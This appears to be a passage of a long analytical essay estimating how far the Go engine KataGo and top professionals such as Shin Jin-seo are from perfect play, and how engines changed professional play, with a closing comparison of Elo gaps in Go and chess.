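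So KataGo isn't reliable even in the last stage of the game, where positions are simplest. Its mistakes lose few points, though. White leads by half a point in these problems, so a one-point mistake is enough to lose the game. Berlekamp and Wolfe also composed the problems to be confusing, and a normal game seldom ends with so many nearly equal corridors.

A better reason for caution comes from Awari, a board game that Romein and Bal solved completely in 2002. According to Husna and Müller, the two best Awari programs were thought to be almost perfect. Checked against the solution, only 82% and 87% of their moves were right. No stronger player existed to punish the errors, so experts had no way to see them, and the same is true of KataGo.

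### Ties between equals

Two perfect players would tie every game at fair komi, so how often an engine ties when it plays itself at a komi of 7 is some evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

Since 2020, the forum user Maharani has published such games in *KataGo self-play games + video reviews*, with area scoring, a komi of 7 and a large search for each move. Black won 10 of the first 41 games, White won 20, and 11 were ties. By the autumn of 2024, the totals for 126 games were 26 wins for Black, 48 for White and 52 ties (Maharani, 2024). Ties rose from 27% of the first 41 games to 48% of the next 85.

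KataGo's networks improved over those years, which probably explains part of the increase. But the series is a hobby project rather than an experiment, and Maharani chose openings for variety. Black always began on one of two corner points, and KataGo rated White's chance of winning at 52% after either. Some of the ties are estimates, because Maharani usually stopped once KataGo rated the position at 50% instead of playing on to a count.

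With area scoring, a mistake normally changes the margin by two points. Suppose that each side makes λ such mistakes per game on average, and that the number k in any one game follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. (Bill Spight suggested this distribution in a forum discussion of players' errors.) The game is a tie when both sides make the same number of mistakes, so

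chance of a tie = the sum over all k of P(k)², where P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

The observed tie rate of 41% corresponds to a λ of about 0.6, or just over one point lost per side per game. If each side lost 10 points a game in this way, only 13% of games would be ties, and if each lost 35, 7% would be.

This calculation makes KataGo look closer to perfect play than it is, because a tie rate depends on how often mistakes occur, not on how large they are. Maharani reports that in game 105 KataGo still evaluated the position as even at move 213, but White won by 24 points through a huge seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. Either the estimate at move 213 was badly wrong or Black lost 24 points late in the game. A few games like that would raise the average loss considerably but barely change the number of ties.

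The other problem is that both sides have the same blind spots. If KataGo misjudges a group and its copy misjudges it in the same way, neither punishes the error as a perfect player would, and the game can still end in a tie. The figure of just over a point a game is therefore a lower limit on KataGo's loss to a perfect player, and the true loss could be many times larger.

### What more search still gains

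Another approach is to give KataGo more search and see how much it improves. If four times as much search made no difference, KataGo would either be playing perfectly or have reached a limit that search cannot overcome.

In spring 2020, the forum user Friday9i ran matches between two copies of KataGo, one with four times as many visits as the other, and looked for the komi that made them even. The results are in *Strength as error distribution*, a thread that moha started in 2019. The table shows how many points the stronger side could give at each level, relative to a normal komi.

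| Visits, stronger side | Visits, weaker side | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 20.7 |
| 160 | 40 | 18.6 |
| 640 | 160 | 12.1 |
| 2,500 | 640 | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 11.2 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 160,000 | 40,000 | 9.0 |

Friday9i played roughly 2,000 games for each of the lower levels and 500 for most of the higher ones. He played only 100 for the last level and considered that result accurate to within about 1.5 points. Even at the highest visit counts, quadrupling the search was worth 9 or 10 points, more than half a full stone. The gain shrinks as visits increase, but only very slowly after 640.

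Friday9i extended the curve to infinite search and added up the remaining gains. He estimated that perfect play was 40 to 80 points better than KataGo with 10,000 visits, or about three to five full stones. The newest network at the time was perhaps half a stone stronger, which reduced the estimated gap to between 2.5 and 4.5 full stones. He called the exercise extremely speculative.

How speculative it is becomes clear from a simple version of the sum. Suppose that each further quadrupling gains r times as much as the one before. Starting from the 9.8 points between 10,000 and 40,000 visits, the total is

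9.8 ÷ (1 − r)

The last two rows of the table give r = 9.0 ÷ 9.8 = 0.92 and a total of 120 points. If the true value of the final measurement is 7.5 points, which is within its margin of error, r is 0.77 and the total is 42. If it is 10.5, the gains are not shrinking and the sum has no limit. Whether KataGo appears to be three stones from perfect play or much further away therefore depends on the hundred games at the end of the table.

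Adding the steps also seems to overstate the total. The table's steps from 40 to 10,000 visits add up to 53 points. Vargo had tested nearly the same gap directly, with 35 visits against 8,000, and found that a three-stone handicap, or 35 points, was about fair. His test was only ten games, and he may have used a different network. But if the direct figure is more accurate, sums like Friday9i's should come down by about a third, from 40–80 points to roughly 27–53.

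A shrinking gain from extra search can also make an engine look closer to perfect play than it is. In the C.3 endgame, more visits made KataGo concentrate on a losing move. An engine that misjudged many positions this way would gain little from extra search and still be far from perfect.

Better networks have also made KataGo stronger since Friday9i's tests. According to the KataGo project page, the network at the end of the 2020 training run was more than 700 Elo points above the previous year's. The KataGo training site lists a move to a much larger network in January 2022 and, a year later, a new design that was about as strong but faster to run. Such gains require more and more training data over time. A participant in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* advised anyone extrapolating to plot Elo against the logarithm of the training data. On such a plot, each doubling of the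 data is an equal step, but takes twice as many new games as the last.

Elo ratings, however, measure how reliably one engine beats another, and both can be well short of perfect play. The two networks in Husna and Müller's study have ratings of 7,098 and 13,489 on KataGo's own scale. By the usual formula, the smaller network would win about one game in ten quadrillion. Yet the larger one, with 100 visits, missed the winning move in a quarter of the original endgame problems.

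### What people who study the games think

In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse is much more optimistic about KataGo. He is fairly confident that it is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He suspects, with less confidence, that a perfect player would gain no more than the value of komi, 7 or 8 points, over a whole game, assuming the player does not know in advance what KataGo will get wrong.

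Morse bases his estimate on the games engines play against themselves and each other. In human games the estimated score goes up and down as the players make mistakes, and at Shin's level a one-point mistake is almost severe. When KataGo plays itself, he says, tactics nearly disappear, and one side gradually falls behind through losses of perhaps a tenth of a point, too small to call mistakes. In tournaments, too, the best engines can only barely beat one another.

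Morse once thought he had caught KataGo in an error. In a self-play game, one side won by two points with a clever tactical move, and he assumed the other side had failed to see it coming 50 moves earlier. The engine's records showed that KataGo had seen the move and allowed it, because that was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by one point.

The story shows how far ahead KataGo can read, but also how hard KataGo's play is for a person to assess. Maharani (2026) lists Morse as an amateur 5 dan, which is strong but far below professional level. When he and KataGo disagree, he is nearly always wrong, so he cannot easily find the errors that would count against his estimate. Shin is better placed to find them. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his own world championship games, has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error and given a different move as correct.

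Another forum user, gennan, guessed a number similar to Morse's. He thought that top engines lose about 10 points a game, and that God could give them a handicap between Black without komi and two stones. He checked this by having KataGo add up the points lost on each move in an AlphaGo Zero self-play game. The total was about 100 points for each player, ten times his guess.

Most of those 100 points are probably not real losses. An engine's estimate of the score drifts a little from move to move even when both sides play well. moha, who tried the same thing with his own games, put the drift at 0.1 to 0.2 points a move. Adding up the falls and ignoring the rises counts this noise as a loss. Gennan's median loss per move, which largely removes the effect of rare large values, was 0.3 points for AlphaGo Zero. Even that would come to nearly 40 points over 125 moves if every move lost the median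 amount.

moha was trying to work out the strength of human players. In his model, a player loses a certain number of points per game compared with perfect play, and the total varies from game to game. He began in 2019 with what he called a very rough guess, that strong professionals lose about 50 points a game, which he translated into three to five stones.

In 2020 he had KataGo examine eight of his own games with 5,000 visits a move. He is an amateur 2 dan, and his losses ranged from 222 to 532 points a game and averaged 318, which was more than he expected. He wrote that if a stone is really worth 14 points, professionals may lose closer to 100 points than to 50, which would put them about seven full stones from perfect play.

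Moha's figure of 100 points is probably too high, as gennan's was. Gennan found that KataGo's totals for a beginner and an amateur 2 dan were about twice what he would expect from the difference in ranks. If the same is true of professionals, moha's 100 points drop back to 50. These totals also count a mistake in full even if the opponent fails to exploit it or makes an equally large one on the next move.

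moha had another idea, which avoids judging single moves. Stronger players are more consistent, and a perfect player would always lose exactly zero points, so one could track how the variation shrinks as players improve and see where it would reach zero. By his reckoning, the standard deviation of a player's total is about 16.5 points for a 1 dan, 11.9 for a 7 dan and 9.9 for a 9 dan. A straight line through the first and last of these reaches zero about twelve ranks above 9 dan. That is far more than anyone believes, and moha himself expected the curve to bend near the top. He had also partly guessed the 9-dan figure.

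### From professionals to perfect play

We can estimate the full distance between professionals and perfect play by adding the gap between professionals and KataGo to the gap between KataGo and perfect play. Based on the match in July, Shin appears to be about 21 points behind KataGo in slow games. For other leading professionals, 35 points is a reasonable upper estimate. The table adds both figures to Morse's and Friday9i's estimates and converts the totals into handicap stones.

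| KataGo's distance from perfect play | Total for Shin | Total for a professional 35 points behind KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points (Morse, less confident) | 28 points, 2.5 stones | 42 points, 3.5 stones |
| 14 points (Morse, fairly confident) | 35 points, 3 stones | 49 points, 4 stones |
| 35 points (Friday9i, low) | 56 points, 4.5 stones | 70 points, 5.5 stones |
| 63 points (Friday9i, high) | 84 points, 6.5 stones | 98 points, 7.5 stones |

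The bottom row is the least plausible. It comes from networks more than six years old and a method that seems to overstate the total. If KataGo were losing 63 points a game, it would be giving up about half a point per move. Two copies tie in 41% of their games, which could hardly happen at that rate of loss unless they shared nearly all their errors.

Morse's lower figure is not very reliable either. It depends on the errors that KataGo and its admirers can find, and the small-board books and endgame tests both turned up errors that KataGo had missed. A distance of 10 to 30 points fits the evidence better than either extreme. That would put Shin 31 to 51 points from perfect play, a handicap of about three or four stones, which is also what professionals estimated before the engines existed.

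The sum holds only if gaps in points can be added, KataGo plays as it did against Shin, and the perfect player ignores KataGo's weaknesses. A perfect player who exploited them could give KataGo many more stones.

### The largest error an engine can make

Tony Wang and other researchers trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Their site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won all of 1,000 games against a KataGo network that, without search, plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Search did not help KataGo much. According to Husna and Müller, the researchers' adversaries won over 99% of games when KataGo did not search and more than 97% when it searched a certain amount.

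The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger and lets it die.

Wu explained in the Go Magic interview why a network might misjudge such a position. A group is safe if it has two eyes, separate empty points inside it that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. To tell a real eye from a false one, players look at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false. This rule works for nearly every group, but it can fail for one that loops back on itself. The best-known example is the two-headed dragon, which appears to have two false eyes but cannot be captured. Such loops are very rare in self-play, so KataGo's network has learned mainly from ordinary groups, and it applies the same patterns to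 loops, where they don't hold.

Under area scoring, losing a ring of 40 stones shifts the margin by at least 80 points, which is more than a six-stone handicap is worth. KataGo can lose this much through a misjudgement that a human player would learn to avoid after seeing a few examples.

KataGo's developers responded by adding many generated positions with rings and similar shapes to the training. Wu said the engine now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Capturing races alone can involve groups with different numbers of free neighbouring points, eyes of different sizes, kos, and sometimes three or four groups at once. A network that has learned most of these combinations will still fail on some of the rest.

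After the July 2026 match, Morse described the most obvious versions of the attack as "sort of patched" and said they would no longer work. Shin did not use them. Morse thought Shin could have tried them, but that this would have been "lame" because anyone could do it. Morse is sure KataGo gets other kinds of positions wrong too. The ring became famous because people can understand it, and there is no reason to expect the others to be as simple.

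One of them was known long before the adversary. In Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, Black or White could immediately capture a string of more than a dozen stones, but capturing it too early loses a larger race. An engine with only normal training is "basically hopeless" there, in Wu's words, because it treats the stones as good as captured. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, describes blind spots for unusual shapes as a general weakness of modern engines. Wu trained a copy of KataGo on this one problem for a week, and about halfway through it began to produce moves he had not seen in other analyses. Volunteers continued the work, and by early 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, their main line ran to 205 moves and ended with White ahead by one point.

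So KataGo can learn to handle a position it once misjudged completely, but someone has to find the position first, even as KataGo gets stronger against ordinary opponents. According to KataGo's page of extra networks, one of them may have been tuned so closely to beat other superhuman engines that it could play badly when behind or in unfamiliar situations.

The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo depends on an opponent who cannot recognise the ring and save it. Shin could, so nobody would expect the adversary to give him two stones, even though the Elo formula would place it about 600 points above KataGo and even further above Shin. Shin's handicap measures how well KataGo plays in positions that come up when both players are trying to play good Go, so it puts no upper limit on how much KataGo can lose in a position built to deceive it.

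## How has professional play changed since the engines, and has the gap narrowed?

Shin Jin-seo has trained with engines since 2017. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's algorithm in 2016 but not the program, so professionals could study its games but could not use it to check their own moves. In February 2017, an update to the program Leela adopted a similar design and became the first publicly available engine stronger than any professional. Leela Zero followed a few months later, and South Korea's national team trained with it.

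Having the program at home probably helped professionals improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that people improve little from seeing an engine's moves alone, and more from seeing the reasoning behind them. An engine on a player's own computer shows the predicted replies and the win rate of each alternative.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes interviews in which Shin Jin-seo described his training. He looked at the engine's suggestions, explored other positions, and used it to predict opponents' early moves. Professionals used to replay a finished game together and discuss where it went wrong, but he said this became almost meaningless once an engine could show the win rate after every move.

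### Grading the opening

Two research groups have used engines to grade professional moves from before and after this change. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, covered the longer period, from 1950 to 2021. (Their lead author is Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher.) They took the first 60 moves of each game, about 5.8 million moves in all, and had KataGo choose its own move in every position. The decision quality of the human move is

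100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97.

The scores hardly rose for 66 years, which the researchers had not expected, and then climbed steeply after 2016. The comparison controls for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger newcomers does not explain the climb. The nearly flat scores before 2016 also support the suspicion that professionals shared mistaken beliefs about the opening, which decades of analysing each other's games had done little to correct.

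The second measure is novelty. For each game, the researchers found the first move that made the whole sequence new to their database and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that first becomes new at move 10 scores 50. Novelty should fall as the database grows and covers more openings, and it did until engines arrived, when it jumped.

Novel moves also improved more than ordinary ones. Before the engines, the move that broke with precedent was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Ordinary moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, nearly eliminating the difference. This doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement, because players may have learned better moves from engines, and many of those moves may have been new.

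Choi and colleagues used a May 2020 version of Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's update, a professional's move lowered the win rate by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, or about 30%.

Those percentages amount to only a few points on the board. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the gain adds up to about 11 percentage points a game. In an even game, one point of score is worth roughly five or six percentage points of win rate, so the gain is about two points. The same conversion for Shin and colleagues' 60 moves gives three or four points. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that better openings have been worth well under half a full stone.

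Even a flawless opening would not gain professionals much more. By the same arithmetic, they lost six or seven points in their first 15 moves before 2017, and some of that apparent loss was noise in the engine's estimates. If a top professional was 35 points or more from perfect play, most of the loss came later in the game.

### Who improved, and when in the game

Choi and colleagues compared professionals under 27, who probably adopted engines sooner, with older ones, because they had no group without access to engines. The younger players' moves improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more than the older players' did. Since the older players were using engines too, the comparison understates the engines' effect. Players in China and Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo had been lower.

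The researchers found no such improvement after the 2015 release of a new version of Crazy Stone, a training partner well below professional strength.

Professionals at every level improved. The researchers found that the top tenth of players reduced their losses by up to 45% and the bottom fifth by up to 49%. Weaker professionals had more to correct, so the gap between players in the opening shrank. MIT Technology Review's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* also reports that engines have narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings, and that they have greatly improved training for women, long the underdogs of professional Go.

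The younger group's advantage was concentrated at the start of the game. It averaged 0.203 percentage points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying each average by its number of moves puts roughly two thirds of the total advantage over those 180 moves in the first 30.

Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, which is greatest when the board is nearly empty, so players have the most to learn from an engine then. A simpler possibility is that only openings recur from game to game, so players can prepare only those. Some improvement later in the game also doesn't show up in win rates, because they barely move once one side is far ahead.

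Players also made fewer serious mistakes. The number of moves that lowered a player's win rate by at least 10 percentage points fell by about a third, and the worst single drop in a game shrank by 22%.

### What changed on the board

The change Go players mention most often is the early corner invasion at the 3-3 point. Professionals used to save it for later, because it gives the opponent strength on the outside, but engines often play it within the first few moves of an even game. Many old joseki disappeared at about the same time.

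In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted how often professionals played each corner pattern from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. The patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly became rare. The most popular pattern of the following years had been almost unknown before then, but soon made up 18.7% of the total.

Variety fell sharply. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13% of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to 37%. The researchers also summed the squares of all the shares to get the chance that two corners picked at random contain the same pattern, which rose from about one in 200 to one in 20.

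Top players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of the patterns started by the highest-ranked tenth of professionals and 53% of those started by the lowest-ranked tenth. The researchers suggest that strong players are better at understanding an unexplained engine move and finding the right continuation. Strong players may also study more. The top players could follow the engine's patterns more closely and still improve less, because they had made fewer mistakes to begin with.

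Because they have prepared these patterns, professionals now also play them faster and spend longer on the later positions that nobody can prepare. This could improve their middle game even if they had learned nothing about it from engines.

The change looks less dramatic if one considers only players' first moves. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared. By his measure, variety had reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when the engines arrived.

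The two results are compatible. The first two moves usually go in different corners, and professionals already knew good places for them. They went wrong in how they continued once the opponent entered a corner. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still opened much as people do, which Beheim takes as evidence that centuries of collective trial and error had worked quite well.

The middle game has changed too, although engines may not be the whole reason. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how far the fate of one part of the board depends on another. They divided each position into groups of stones and contested areas, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each group and area changed. They repeated this many times and strongly linked the groups and areas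 whose forecasts changed together, especially those close to each other. They summarised the tension in a position by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when one move can affect several unsettled fights at once.

In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, then rose and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since stayed above its pre-2007 level and is now only slightly below the level in engine games. Greater skill alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of it by fighting at close quarters all over the board.

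Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise, in 2008, with Crazy Stone and similar early programs. This is hard to believe because those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Crazy Stone's later release had no visible effect on the quality of play. Something else must have started the trend, perhaps the growth of online play or a different mix of players in the tournaments sampled. Engines may then have accelerated it. Professionals still handle tense positions worse than engines do, and their error rate in balanced games rises steadily through the late middle game as the fights accumulate.

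### How often professionals play the engine's move

The most quoted measure of the engines' influence is the share of a player's moves that match an engine's first choice. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* puts Shin Jin-seo's share at over 37%. The website Live in the Future gives 37.5% for him and 28.5% for the average professional, and attributes the numbers to data from the Korean Baduk League. Both reports are second-hand, so the exact values are uncertain. At those rates, Shin would match the engine about 11 more times than the average professional over the 120 moves that one player makes in a long game.

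The rate at which professionals' moves match an engine's depends heavily on how it is measured. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's choice, which is higher than Shin Jin-seo's share even though most of the period they studied came before the engines, but they counted only the first 60 moves. Many moves in Go are also obvious to any strong player, such as saving a group that the opponent is about to capture, so matching the engine on them is not evidence of training with engines. Agreement rates are comparable only if they use the same engine, number of visits and stage of the game.

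A move that differs from the engine's first choice may lose almost nothing, because in a quiet position the top five moves may be within a tenth of a point of one another. Two professionals who match the engine's first choice equally often can therefore differ greatly in strength if one makes small errors and the other large ones.

In their study of move quality, Choi and colleagues used how often players' moves matched an engine's to show that players had learned from engines. After 2017, the rate at which the younger group chose the engine's top move rose by 3.1 percentage points more than the older group's. The difference was only 1.8 points when any of the engine's top five moves counted as a match. The researchers conclude that people learn the best move in preference to the others. But professionals may already have been choosing among the top five most of the time, which would have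 left less room for that rate to rise.

### Memory, judgement and circular grading

Better scores could mean that professionals remember more engine moves or that they judge unfamiliar positions better. They could also mean that players have adopted the engine's style, which raises the scores it gives them without making them much stronger.

Shin and colleagues tested the first explanation in several ways. They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. They also looked at later moves, because by move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game, and found improvement up to about move 50. Professionals also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated before 2016. If players had merely copied such games, their openings should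 then have looked less novel, but the jump in novelty remained.

These tests show that professionals were not just reciting whole games, but they are weaker evidence against recall of shorter sequences. A player can recall a whole joseki, which may begin at move 25 or 35, even when the full board position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or the first choice of the engine the player uses at home. Players can also prepare for an opponent's departures, as Shin Jin-seo did by using his engine to predict them. The 600,000 added moves equal only 10,000 openings of 60 moves, far fewer than the profession could have explored.

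Circular grading is a particular problem for Choi and colleagues' study of move quality, because professionals of those years trained with Leela Zero and the study also used it to grade their moves. Suppose two joseki are equal under perfect play, but the engine wrongly rates one two percentage points lower. A player who switches to the other will score better without playing any better. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, which the first wave of players had not trained with, and found a similar rise in move quality. One engine's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but engines of the same general design can share an error.

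Results of games between people provide a check that does not depend on engine evaluations. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. The younger players had probably learned more from engines, though they may also have improved for other reasons as the older group aged.

With other factors held constant, the younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. Choi and colleagues estimate that better opening moves explain about 19% of this, or less than half a percentage point. The opening scores improved far more visibly than the results, partly because a small advantage after 30 moves often disappears in the next 200.

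If memory explains the gains, they should vanish when a game begins from an unusual but balanced position. An organiser could place a dozen stones at random, let KataGo find the komi that makes the position even, and compare how much professionals lose there with their losses in a normal opening. If judgement has improved, players who studied with engines should still do better from such positions than equally talented players who did not. That comparison becomes harder every year because fewer players remain who have not studied with engines.

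To avoid the circularity, researchers could regrade the same games with a program of a different design, or with so much search that its evaluations no longer resemble those of the engines players use at home. Exact solvers would be better still for the endgame. If professionals now make fewer provable endgame errors than they did before 2016, an engine's bias could not explain the improvement. None of the studies described here includes such a test.

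The evidence suggests that professionals have improved through both memory and better judgement. They clearly remember many engine sequences, and the gains are concentrated in the opening, which suggests that memory explains much of the measured progress. But the decline in serious mistakes and the improvement up to move 50 are easier to explain if their judgement has improved as well.

### Copying and creativity

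Better play has not necessarily made Go a better game. Shin and colleagues quote Lee Sedol as saying after his match that AlphaGo made him question human creativity and realise he had to study more. He has since criticised how professionals study, objecting that copying from an answer key is not art. His complaint fits what happened in the corners, where players once had many styles and now choose from a few approved patterns.

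Professionals also followed authority before the engines. Beheim describes one reply for White that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable winning record. In 1996 Go Seigen judged it inferior to the alternatives, and professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. But players could ask Go Seigen for his reasons or argue with him, whereas an engine gives only moves and numbers. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told MIT Technology Review that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind engine moves.

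Ashe Vazquez Nuñez's 2026 essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* reports that students at the author's Go school used engines to cheat, mostly out of curiosity and laziness rather than for money or titles. They would start a game normally, get stuck on an annoying move, and glance at an engine already running on a second screen. The essay argues that people value the human drama of a game more than perfect moves, and notes that human chess thrives online while hardly anyone follows the computer championship.

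This is one school's experience and is weak evidence of how professionals behave in tournaments, but it does point to a real danger in training. Players learn the most from working out a position when they are stuck, so someone who always looks up the answer may memorise a lot without developing much judgement.

Nate Morse thinks that studying with engines has mostly helped human play. The best example supporting his view is Shin Jin-seo's match, since Shin had learned the long joseki in the second game from KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the event as an attempt to show that people can learn to play better with AI. Memorised answers would have been little use in the third game, where Shin left the openings he had practised. Lee's objection is partly about what makes the game worth playing, which wins can't address.

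### Has the gap in stones narrowed?

If professionals now lose fewer points than they did in 2015, they are closer to perfect play, which has not changed. They may still be no closer to the best engine, because engines have also improved. If professionals gained five points and engines gained ten, for example, professionals would need five more points of handicap than before.

Ratings cannot show whether professionals have become stronger since the engines arrived or narrowed the gap, because Elo measures a player against the others in the same pool. If every professional improved by the same amount, their ratings would not change. Live in the Future gives Shin Jin-seo's rating as 3,697, the highest any human has reached, compared with around 3,600 for Ke Jie in 2017. Shin's record rating shows that he is unusually far ahead of his contemporaries, who may or may not be stronger than the players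 Ke faced.

The handicap games are no better as a measure of how much professionals have improved. Shin Jin-seo did far better at two stones in 2026 than professionals did against Fine Art in 2018, but the engine, time limits, prize money and player were all different. Park Jung-sang's impression is that study with engines has been worth up to a full stone, or 14 points. He may be right, but better openings seem to account for only two to four of those points. The rest would have to come from the middle game and endgame, where the evidence of improvement is weaker.

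A proper test would have leading professionals play the same copy of KataGo at two stones every few years, with its network, visits, handicap setting, rules and time limit unchanged. Some games should start from unfamiliar balanced positions, so that players could not win by memorising the old engine's replies. All players should have the same access to the engine for practice beforehand, because its weaknesses will become better known with time.

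Smaller improvements take more games to detect. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration for Shin Jin-seo's match, that 14 extra points raise a professional's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. An improvement of seven points, or half a full stone, would then raise it from 50% to 75%. Detecting that with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance threshold, takes about 55 games in each period. An improvement of three points, about what the openings seem to have contributed, would raise the chance only to 62%, and detecting it would take nearly 300 games in each period.

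Such a series could measure progress from now on, but it cannot show how strong professionals were in 2015, because they have all since had years to study with engines. The nearest substitute would be to train two networks in the same way, one to imitate professional games from before 2016 and the other to imitate recent ones. Each could then play thousands of games with handicap stones against the same copy of KataGo. Imitation captures a player's habits better than the ability to read out a long fight, so each network would probably be weaker than the people it copied. If both were weaker by about the same amount, the difference between their fair handicaps would give a first estimate, in points, of how much professional play has improved.

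## Why does the room above human play look different in Go and in chess?

The same gap between two players can look small or large depending on the unit. Shin Jin-seo would lose nearly every even game against KataGo, though he is only about one and a half full stones behind it. Chess players usually measure the gap between people and engines in Elo, and draws in chess can hide much of a difference in skill.

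### One gap in several units

Judging by Shin's match, his fair handicap in slow games was about two stones, or 21 points. That averages 0.18 points a move over the 120 moves a player makes in a long game.

To turn points into a chance of winning, we also need to know how much a player's losses vary from game to game. If they never varied, KataGo would win every even game by about 21 points. In moha's model, the total that a 9 dan loses in a game has a standard deviation of 9.9 points. For KataGo we can use 5.6, which moha derived by assuming that two points change the chance of winning by ten percentage points, roughly as they do in engines' own estimates. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of

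√(9.9² + 5.6²) = 11.4 points

and KataGo's 21-point advantage is 1.85 times as large. Under a normal distribution, Shin would win 3% of even games, which corresponds to a difference of about 590 Elo points. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger gap.

| Unit | One full stone | Two handicap stones | Three handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stones | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Points | 14 | 21 | 35 |
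| Points per move | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Weaker side's chance in an even game | 11% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Elo difference | 360 | 590 | 1,200 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the rest. moha partly guessed the figure for 9 dans, and if KataGo's losses varied as much as the 9 dans' losses, Shin would win 7% of even games and trail by only 460 Elo.

Stones and points also stop being equivalent at very large handicaps. In moha's thread, Bill Spight pointed out that a player can give 40 stones or more but cannot give 600 points, because the board has only 361. He thought engines might one day be able to give top professionals six stones but not 75 points. White can make a handicap stone useless by playing well around it, but cannot reduce the points given as komi.

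### Why Elo per point rises

A full stone is worth about 14 points at every level, but it changes the result more often when the players are strong. moha quotes the European Go Federation's winning percentages for players who face an opponent one stone stronger without a handicap. The table shows these percentages converted to Elo, along with two of moha's own figures.

| Level | Chance against a player one stone stronger | Elo per full stone |
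|---|---|---|
| 9 kyu, a middling amateur | 33% | 120 |
| Amateur 1 dan | 25% | 190 |
| Amateur 7 dan | 20% | 240 |
| 9 dan (moha's estimate) | 16% | 290 |
| Two points worth ten percentage points | 3.7% | 570 |

moha's explanation is that strong players make fewer and smaller errors, so their totals vary less. A weak player who is 14 points worse than the opponent can still win when the opponent blunders away a large group. Between two professionals this seldom happens.

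The effect becomes extreme near perfect play. Suppose a player averages five mistakes a game, each losing two points, and otherwise plays perfectly. This player loses an average of 10 points a game, less than a full stone is worth. At fair komi, a perfect opponent wins every game in which the player makes a mistake and ties the rest. If the number of mistakes follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of a game with none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Counting a tie as half a win, the player scores 0.34% and is about 990 Elo points below perfect play. Yet a full stone would make this player the favourite, because he would have to make more than seven mistakes to lose. zermelo imagined a player like this in the thread with hyperpape.

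The Elo difference also depends on how consistent the players are. moha describes three players who lose an average of 100, 110 and 115 points a game, with standard deviations of 10, 15 and 30. The first beats the second 71% of the time but beats the third, who is weaker on average, only 68% of the time, because the third player's results vary so much that some of his games are very good. This inconsistency would partly count as strength in a rating based on even games, while a fair handicap depends only on the averages.

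### The draw margin in chess

In Go with a half-point komi, finishing half a point ahead is worth as much as finishing 50 points ahead. In chess, a player has to checkmate the opposing king, and a small advantage is often not enough to force it. A player can also claim a draw if the same position comes up three times, for example because one side keeps giving check and the other cannot escape. A wide band of positions between those White can win and those Black can win are draws with correct play. The starting position is probably in that band, though nobody has proved it. A small error usually leaves the game inside the band.

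An invented example shows how much draws can shrink an Elo difference. Suppose that two players' games are scored in points, and that the stronger player's margin averages 1 point with a standard deviation of 3. If every positive margin is a win, the stronger player wins 63% of games, a difference of about 93 Elo. Now suppose that the players are exactly as strong as before, but all margins within 7 points are draws. Then 97% of games are draws, and the stronger player scores 51%, a difference of about 7 Elo.

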